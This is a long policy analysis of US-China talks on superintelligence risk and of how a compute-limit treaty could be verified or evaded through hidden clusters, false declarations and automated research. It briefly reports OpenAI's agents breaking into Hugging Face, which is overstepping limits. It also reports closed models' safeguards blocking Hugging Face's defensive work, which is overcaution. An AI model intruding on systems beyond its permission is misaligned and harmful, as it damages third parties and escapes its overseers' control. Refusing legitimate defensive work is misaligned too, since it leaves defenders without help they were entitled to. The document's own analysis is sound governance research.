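On the morning of 24 September, before his summit with Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

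The summit still produced two agreements, one to hold a regular US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and one to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

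The channel is a real commitment, but it does not require either country to restrain itself. As of mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on governments reporting honestly. A government that reports an accident reveals something about how capable its models are, so it has a reason to report late or not at all, and a government with a secret project would not report that project.

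An alert channel is more useful for preventing misunderstandings. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company based in the United States. If they had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate American attack, and a prompt warning from Washington could have prevented a dangerous reaction.

Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead by at least a year and perhaps two. The usual estimates of the lead are much smaller.

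Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest version of the common guidelines that the Institute for Progress recommends, and either side could take part without slowing its AI development.

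### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the forum that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports the remark differently, with Trump opposing "robust" regulation. Opposing "robust" regulation would mean rejecting strict rules in general, while opposing "globalist" regulation leaves more room for a deal between two countries.

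The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced such a deal, or at least the intention to make one. He said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", so he and Xi were going to set up joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

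Bessent gave the only specific example. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The narrower version would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets once a commander had ordered the operation. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes, and they would still have to decide what counts as a major operation.

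The Chinese account of the meeting is less detailed. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but it mentions neither joint guardrails nor a rule on military decisions. China may well accept both, since they fit what Xi said, but so far the public evidence that it has comes from Washington.

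The military understanding has a precedent in a November 2024 statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was also political rather than legal, and the two countries took two years to extend it to other military operations. Neither statement limits how capable an AI system may be, so a company could build a superintelligence without violating either, as long as an officer approved any major operation the system planned.

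### The White House Accord

The most detailed American document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed on 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed, as did Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. China is not a party to the accord.

The companies accepted four layers of control, according to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

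- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

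These measures overlap with what Scholefield and colleagues want from a conditional treaty, such as scrutiny during training and outside audits. But the accord has no test that would require a company to pause and no limit on the size of a training run, and the auditors report to the company's own board. To show Beijing that its laboratories were keeping a promise, a government would need the auditors to report to somebody outside the company.

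Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, described it as a set of principles and voluntary commitments. Johnson's description is the accurate one. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord contains no penalties or means of enforcement, and does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) also reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories agreed, however, that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

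In December, according to Reuters, the White House got the six companies to agree to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there is an agreed standard to audit against. The dates make the promises easier to check, but a company that missed one would still face only embarrassment.

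The accord shows that an administration opposed to regulation will ask companies for outside audits, and that fierce competitors will sign the same document. That is a small step towards the national regulators that a treaty would need. But it is poor evidence that Washington would accept limits, because Trump presented the accord as an alternative to regulation and asked for "tremendous self-regulation".

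### What the companies asked for

Some of the accord's signatories want more than it contains. On 23 September Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. Amodei said that no leader, company or nation could manage the threat alone. He proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system.

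Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg observes that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it is in a race it cannot escape.

Amodei's position is harder for Beijing to accept because he has paired his call for a slower pace with export controls that would keep China behind. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that American law require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. His reasoning is similar to Shulman's, that a country with a secure lead can be more careful, but from China's side the policy is hard to distinguish from a plan to win slowly.

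Other executives disagree with them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has not joined the two in calling for government rules. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a greater risk than powerful AI itself. His staff tried to use closed American models to defend against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they used an open model from China instead. His example is a problem for treaties that would restrict the release of model weights, but less of a problem for a ceiling on future training, which would leave existing models available to defenders.

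### Congress and American voters

If an American president wanted a binding treaty, two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve it, which means 67 votes when everyone attends. A president can avoid the vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor could drop it. Beijing would have to consider that risk when deciding how much to give up in return, and any American company that had to scrap a project would have to consider it too.

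The Senate is far from the 67 votes a treaty would need. After the accord, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about AI's risks, and a few legislators have backed a ban on superintelligence. Most of the pressure described in reports on the accord came from campaigners and from Democrats, who cannot supply 67 votes by themselves.

American voters are more open to slower AI development than their president is. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. The question was about domestic rules, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or to a halt that took away a useful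 product.

In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres, KJZZ reports. They complained mostly about noise and pollution, but stopping data centres for local reasons also slows the growth of computing power. Politicians might also find a treaty easier to defend to voters who already dislike the buildings. Trump responded by telling communities to make the companies pay, and said, "Don't shut them off."

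He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. This policy would put more of the world's AI hardware under one government. Inspectors would have fewer countries to visit, but the United States would have even more to lose from a halt.

### What Beijing has said

Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI more readily than Trump does. Xi used the phrase "under human control" in Washington and again in Shenzhen. On 23 October his foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that China and the United States should guard against risks and "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

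China's World AI Cooperation Organization began with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it. That goal conflicts with restricting access to AI for safety reasons. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology." MIRI's plan to sell chips only to treaty members and Trager's plan to cut off uncertified states would both deny technology for the sake of safety.

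No Chinese official offered in these statements to cap training, admit foreign inspectors or report on a Chinese laboratory. Roytburg points out that Xi's language closely matches what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, and that it lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party while Trump claims that China shares his hands-off approach.

Chinese officials reacted with hostility to Amodei's call to slow AI development, which they took as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Trump made a similar accusation against China in September, telling reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead.

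China's talk of human control may still be sincere, since its ruling party keeps tight control over society and has good reason to fear a machine that nobody can control. But China has not yet had to give anything up to back its words. Stronger evidence of sincerity would be a Chinese warning, through the new channel, about an accident at a Chinese company that the Americans did not already know about.

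### Chips are a source of conflict

The two governments were in dispute over AI hardware while their presidents discussed AI safety. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

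China could take countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and Beijing could tighten its rare earth controls again. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in the article, thinks Beijing will try to avoid this because it would destroy the trade truce, which runs until 10 January.

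This dispute matters for a treaty because MIRI's coalition depends on the two countries jointly controlling the supply of chips, and the United States is now using that supply against China. The longer this continues, the more reason China has to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence, because China was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Trump said that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

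The United States could offer better chips in exchange for inspections of the buildings that house them. China would get hardware it wants, and the Americans would learn how Chinese companies use it. The low demand for H200s suggests that China would not concede much for second-tier chips. Offering the best chips would shrink the lead that Bessent calls the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so the trade would make sense only to an American government that worried more about uncontrolled AI than about Chinese AI.

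### What other countries could add or withhold

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control parts of the chip supply that neither superpower can easily replace. If they enforced a treaty's export rules, a state outside the treaty would struggle to equip a large project. If one refused, the other members might be unable to close the gap. The four could in principle also press the United States, whose companies need these supplies too. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American military protection, so they are much more likely to follow the United States than to coerce it.

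Taiwan is a special problem because Beijing regards it as Chinese territory and would object to any treaty that treated it as a state. Xi raised Taiwan at the Shenzhen meeting where AI was discussed, and said the American side should "do the right thing". APEC avoids this problem by calling its members economies, which allows Taiwan to take part under the name Chinese Taipei. An agreement on chips could use the same wording.

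APEC's handling of AI is discouraging. AI regulation was one of the two subjects that China was expected to push hardest as host. The leaders of the 21 economies agreed on a text with 23 points, but on AI they only praised the forum's efforts to advance discussions, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) ("Energy security or supply chains, the keys to the summit"). The wording on AI was weak even though APEC cannot make binding decisions and a stronger text would have committed its members to little.

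The G20 is unlikely to go further this year. The United States holds the presidency and has cut the agenda to a few subjects, with AI listed under innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*.

### Thirteen years in Geneva

Talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly a large group of states can move. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for such weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, *The Science Diplomat* reported, and the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

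If the experts finish on time, the text will be ready 15 years after discussions began. If it is a treaty, states would then have to sign and ratify it.

Part of this delay is specific to Geneva, where many states take part and the most powerful of them already use or are developing the weapons in question. Two governments can move much faster. Bessent proposed the incident channel and the two presidents agreed to it within the same week. But they agreed quickly because the channel requires them to give up almost nothing, while a ceiling on training would require both countries to give up something they are spending enormous sums to get. The American position in Geneva is also a warning for treaty drafters, because Washington preferred a non-binding text even for weapons that it understands far better than superintelligence.

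### What each side would need to see

Neither government has published the terms on which it would accept a binding limit, so those terms have to be inferred from what its leaders say and do.

The United States would probably want a way to verify that China had stopped without relying on Chinese honesty. It would also want an agreement with few parties. Trump has rejected anything "globalist" at the UN and APEC while promising guardrails between "the two of us", so a treaty run by Washington and Beijing would suit him better than one run by a UN agency. He would also have to change his mind about the danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leading country is more willing to pause because it has a lead to protect. Trump says the United States is well ahead, yet he refuses to slow down. Either he thinks the risk of losing control is very low, or he does not believe that a pause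 would hold.

China would probably want relief from chip controls, one of Xi's main requests in September, and an equal say in the rules. It would need some assurance that the agreement would not keep it behind the United States permanently. An American promise to share the benefits of advanced AI might help, but Trump has said he does not want to "open it up" while the United States is leading.

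These conditions conflict, since the American government wants to keep its lead and the Chinese government wants to close it. Both would be easier to meet if leaders came to believe that whoever built a superintelligence would lose control of it, which would make the lead worth little. Xi's statements are closer to this view than Trump's, though Trump's remark that the technology may be "too super" is a change from his September speech.

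Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) ("Trump said that Xi Jinping will attend the G20 summit in Miami"). It would be their fourth meeting of 2026. They already have tariff cuts and the trade truce to discuss there, and the joint guardrails still have no text.

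## Whether cheating could be seen in time

Washington and Beijing would each need early proof that the other was keeping its promise. If a state finishes a forbidden model and copies it before anyone notices, the others learn what happened but can no longer prevent it. The treaty therefore has to pass this test:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

Suppose intelligence agencies need three months to notice a secret project, governments need two more to agree on what the agencies have found, and stopping the project takes another month. The whole response takes six months, so governments could stop a project that needs a year, but one that needs four months would finish first.

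In Gan's main example, an agreement is not worthwhile if a country has less than about 6.9 months to respond to a secret restart. Deterring a rival with equal computing power takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Both figures depend on assumed payoffs.

Cheating can be detected before the forbidden run begins, because a state first has to get chips, find a building and connect the power. Each month of warning at that stage gives others another month to respond.

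### How far sixteen chips can get

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft ban, lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings. A cluster of that size would need a week to reach the lower of the draft's two thresholds and two years to reach the higher, though both times depend on how fast each chip works.

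An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit number format. The figure checks out against a start-up's plan for 2,048 of them with a combined speed of 2,026 × 10<sup>15</sup>, which Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, include in a survey of undersea sites. The chip is about twice as fast in the 8-bit format, so 10<sup>15</sup> *useful* operations per second is reasonable for a chip working at half its 8-bit peak. Sixteen chips then perform 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, and the times are

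10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>5</sup> seconds, or about a week, and

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about two years.

If the chips achieved only 40% of this speed, the times would be 18 days and five years.

The two years of warning could shrink to days. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of 81 in four years, and the two-year project would then take about nine days. At the faster rate that MIRI estimated in December 2025, a factor of sixty in one year, the project would take about twelve days after one year.

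Sixteen chips can fit in two servers, so nobody is likely to find them by looking for buildings. The limit therefore depends on the draft's restrictions on research.

### What can be seen from outside

Bigger clusters compute faster but are easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how detection gets harder as a facility shrinks. The table below puts their descriptions beside the time each cluster would need to reach two possible ceilings, assuming 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second per chip and no interruptions. The lower ceiling is MIRI's, and the higher one, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, comes from two other proposals in their comparison.

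| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 116 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
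| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 116 days |

Data centres stand out in satellite images mainly because of their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but may need an array of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one. One program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but below 10,000 chips a data centre looks much like an ordinary building.

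Electricity records are another clue because data centres draw power steadily day and night. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States has 137 known ones. Utilities would have to share their records, which a government hiding a project would not allow, but satellites can observe sites without its permission.

Under a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a site large enough for satellites to find reliably could break the rule in a little over a day, so imagery would be useful only while the site was being built. A ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> is much easier to police, because a state would need about 63,000 chips to reach it within six months, compared with 63 for the lower ceiling. But the higher ceiling also permits much more capable models.

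All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Some people have suggested that a state might hide its chips under the sea. Teague and colleagues found that power and cooling would be manageable for 100,000 H100s underwater but that repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, and today's undersea capsules have to surface for repairs. Construction would also attract attention, because only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need the same kind of pressure hull, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary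 power cables. Teague and colleagues think a cheater would more likely go underground or use an ordinary industrial building.

### Following the chips

Governments can also count chips as they leave the factory. Few companies make advanced chips and their parts, so Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track every new AI chip from production to a monitored building, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused. Parties would declare the chips they already had. If the tracking worked, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the beginning.

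That first search would be hard. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would identify many of these owners but leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips are unlikely to be in one place, but if they were, they could perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about 12 days.

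Knowing who owns the chips also does not establish where they are. Epoch AI has used public sources to identify the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and legal powers should be able to locate far more.

Supporters of Plan A, a US-China plan published by the AI Futures Project, are more optimistic. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that states could declare. They put the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and say it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with declared projects.

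If the 99% figure is right, about 200,000 chips are still unaccounted for. A secret project of that size would fall behind while the declared projects kept improving, but it could slowly catch up if they paused. Plan A includes such a pause from 2035 to 2040, so the assurance that a cheater cannot keep pace is weakest when the parties rely on it most.

### What the chips are doing

Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are used for. A company could train a forbidden model in a publicly known building while claiming to use the chips to answer customers' questions. Self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers.

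Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe three technical ways to check such a claim.

The first method uses features inside the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its software is genuine, then keeps a protected record of the code and model it runs. An inspector compares the record with what the company declared. This process, called attestation, could reveal the most about a chip's work. But the inspector has to trust the chip's maker, so China would be relying on American designs and the United States on Chinese ones. Owners might also have to replace older chips that lack secure features.

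The second attaches a device to the cables between chips. Both countries inspect the device beforehand, and it records the traffic so that analysts can check whether the traffic matches the declared work. The device could work with existing machines, although the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.

The third uses power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computation took place. Inspectors then re-run some of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trust, to check that the jobs were real and took as much computation as the company said. If the meters indicated that a site with 10,000 chips performed 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month, but the declared jobs added up to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the missing 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be six times MIRI's ceiling for new training runs.

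A forbidden run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be only about 4% of that site's monthly output, so the meters must be more accurate than that to detect it. At a site ten times as large, it would be about 0.4%. A ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would not require such accuracy at the smaller site, which could not reach it in a month even if it did nothing else.

Spot checks help inspectors find false declarations. If 4% of the declared jobs were false and inspectors could always recognise a false one, re-running 74 randomly chosen jobs would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a cheater could design jobs that pass the test while doing something else, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes among the unsolved problems.

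### People who would know

Baker and colleagues add three methods that depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, so governments could start using them soon. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

A secret project is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If each person who knew had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 people would have about an 87% chance of exposure within the year, and one with ten people would have an 18% chance. In practice the chances are not independent, because colleagues share the same fears and loyalties. Still, a large cluster that breaks down every few hours needs technicians, who are potential witnesses.

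AI could reduce this advantage. If AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, a secret project would need fewer researchers, and the state could select them for their loyalty.

Intelligence agencies can also watch non-parties. The Institute for Progress expects governments to rely heavily on them if a deal is made before better tools are ready, and compares this with the way American agencies track nuclear material to support the IAEA. Intelligence is better at finding sites than at determining what they compute. It is also hard to use in public, since a government that proves its accusation may expose its source.

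### How ready the methods are

The verification reports of 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that the technical tools are unfinished, but they are fairly hopeful about finishing them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that rules on data-centre computation would be unverifiable if states adopted them today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. The estimate uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread a training run over many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. Under the report's scheme, states would install special checking hardware in data centres and build a jointly verified data centre to analyse the results without exposing secrets. The report estimates that rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be only partly verifiable after five years.

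Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the checks inside and outside the chips until much more research is done. They considered thousands of chips running for months, so their optimism does not extend to small hidden clusters.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress wrote that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification. It proposed competitions in which teams would get real computing clusters and make mock agreements with each other, with prizes for cheating undetected and for catching cheats.

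*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes some pilots that have begun. Amodo is testing cable monitors on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test cluster of H100 servers that a government-funded team is trying to defeat, and the team will publish the failures as well as the successes. Both firms would benefit from a market for verification, so the published failures will be more informative than the firms' confidence in their own systems.

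On 24 November 2026, four days after Trump announced joint guardrails, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers on how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. It groups the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. It says that these vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. The paper does not commit either government to anything, but it gives negotiators a shared vocabulary. It also proposes research on verification methods that both countries would trust, which would help with the problem of relying on the other side's hardware.

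Governments that needed an agreement sooner could use inspectors in place of technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* stresses that physical access to data centres can often substitute for methods that do not exist yet. As a last resort, inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this check as reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

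A complete shutdown is much easier to verify today than a rule that lets chips keep working. It would also be far more disruptive, because hospitals, businesses and all other users of AI rely on the same chips. The Institute for Progress similarly argues that without better verification tools, "pacing" could turn into a pause.

### Better inspection is also better spying

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so checking the ban required inspections, and each one was also an opportunity to spy. The two governments had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

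Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article for the website War on the Rocks, uses this history to explain why better technology might not make an AI agreement easier. Whether three inspections were too few or seven were enough was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept, not something scientists had calculated.

Daley's test case is a fairly mild agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and any such run left undeclared would be illegal. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint technical body would compare the records with the known stock of chips and ask for access when something looked wrong. The agreement would give each side warning but would not limit how capable a model could be.

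To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, the monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. They would also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A state that worries about this will release less information. The other side will then become less certain and demand more access, and opponents of the treaty at home can use the uncertainty to demand even more.

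Daley argues that AI makes this worse because a system that is better at finding a forbidden run in the data is also better at finding secrets there. A state has to consider what future AI might extract from records it hands over today, so better monitoring tools can make agreement harder.

Daley wants monitoring channels to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected country check what the monitors collected and kept. He calls this "filterability" and says that nobody has yet shown it can work against a hostile state. Dong, a Chinese scholar, is more confident about part of this. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such proofs are useful for checking declared work, but they do not show that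 a country has no undeclared computers.

Daley's argument is strongest against agreements like the one he describes, where inspectors must measure large runs inside busy laboratories. Inspecting a switched-off site would reveal much less, and a rule against all large training runs needs less detail than a rule about which ones count. MIRI's draft would still allow chips to run approved models, so its inspectors would face much of the same problem. Both governments already spy on each other's AI projects, so each probably knows some of the secrets that inspections would expose.

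Opponents of the 1963 test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions, and critics could always choose the most worrying ones. Daley expects the same tactic to be used against an AI treaty, where anyone can describe a clever way to cheat and declare the whole treaty unverifiable. Studies like the one on undersea data centres are a good answer, because they examine what a particular trick would cost and how a rival might notice it.

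Daley recommends joint testing before either side fixes its negotiating position. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, where an international expert group spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That pace is discouraging for AI, since few people who want an AI treaty think they have twenty years. Governments can also pay for the research without waiting for a deal. The American military's Project Vela developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty, and Harack and colleagues note that new methods for verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

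### Telling a superintelligence project from ordinary AI

Some critics think verification is hopeless because AI has so many uses. An article for the National Institute for Public Policy calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology, with countries competing over chips, factories, talent and energy. Advocates of a treaty reply that a superintelligence project would stand out because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

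Both sides are partly right, and which of them matters more depends on the rule. Daley, borrowing from Vaynman and Volpe, contrasts a missile silo, a large, fixed object with one purpose, with a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or germ weapons. A frontier data centre is as conspicuous as a silo and as versatile as a fermenter. Satellites can detect it, but a site that trains a dangerous model may look exactly like one that runs a popular chatbot.

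The dual-use objection is much stronger against a rule that forbids only *dangerous* training, or only AI research by AI systems, than against a limit on training compute. A compute limit applies whatever the model is for, but under the other rules inspectors would have to judge the content of the work. Companies use the same coding models to write accounting software and to improve their next model.

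Inspectors can probably tell a very large project from ordinary AI use, which helps as long as dangerous AI development requires very large projects. They would find it much harder to recognise a dangerous project no bigger than an ordinary one.

### Gains that a limit on training misses

A developer can improve a finished model in ways that a limit on training barely restricts. MIRI's draft tries to address one of these, further training of existing models, by setting a lower ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for it. A site with 10,000 chips could do that much training in under three hours, using about 0.4% of its monthly output, so the meters would have to be ten times as precise as they would for a new training run at the draft's higher ceiling.

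Another way is to give a model more computation when it answers. Daley points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, can gain new abilities this way without another training run. To an inspector, the extra computation looks like permitted use. Inspectors could limit the computing power available to each user or task, but they would have to look much more closely at what customers are doing.

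Automated research is a more serious problem because it weakens the limit itself. A company could run thousands of copies of an approved model on approved chips to search for more efficient training methods, and each success would reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model. The Institute for Progress describes an Anthropic experiment in which the company's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, achieved 23%. The experiment involved safety research, but developing better training methods takes similar skills.

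Amodo lists claims that verification might one day support, including "this compute is only being used for inference" and "this is a specific model that passed certain tests". A laboratory automating its research could truthfully make both claims. To catch it, inspectors would need to know what the model was working on. They would have to read its instructions, or have a trusted AI inspector, of the kind Shulman proposed, read them and report only violations. A treaty could instead forbid companies to use strong models for AI research at all, but inspectors would have the same trouble checking that.

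Progress in algorithms also puts the verification timetable in doubt. If the tools take five years to build and the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, that result will need 243 times less computation by the time the tools are ready. Training that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would then take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft requires monitoring. Sixteen chips could do it in three days. Negotiators could lower the thresholds, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as thresholds drop, the search for hidden chips will fail before other parts of verification. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, which would matter more at lower thresholds.

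This is the best argument for tracking chips now, with whatever inspectors and intelligence are available, and for restricting some research before anyone can verify the restriction well. It is also an argument against a long halt that relies on compute limits alone.

An agreement may be more likely to end through open breakdown than through cheating. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, describes the breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects. If a government openly expels the inspectors, the other parties know at once and only have to decide and act. But that government may also have large, working clusters that the treaty itself helped to gather in one place.

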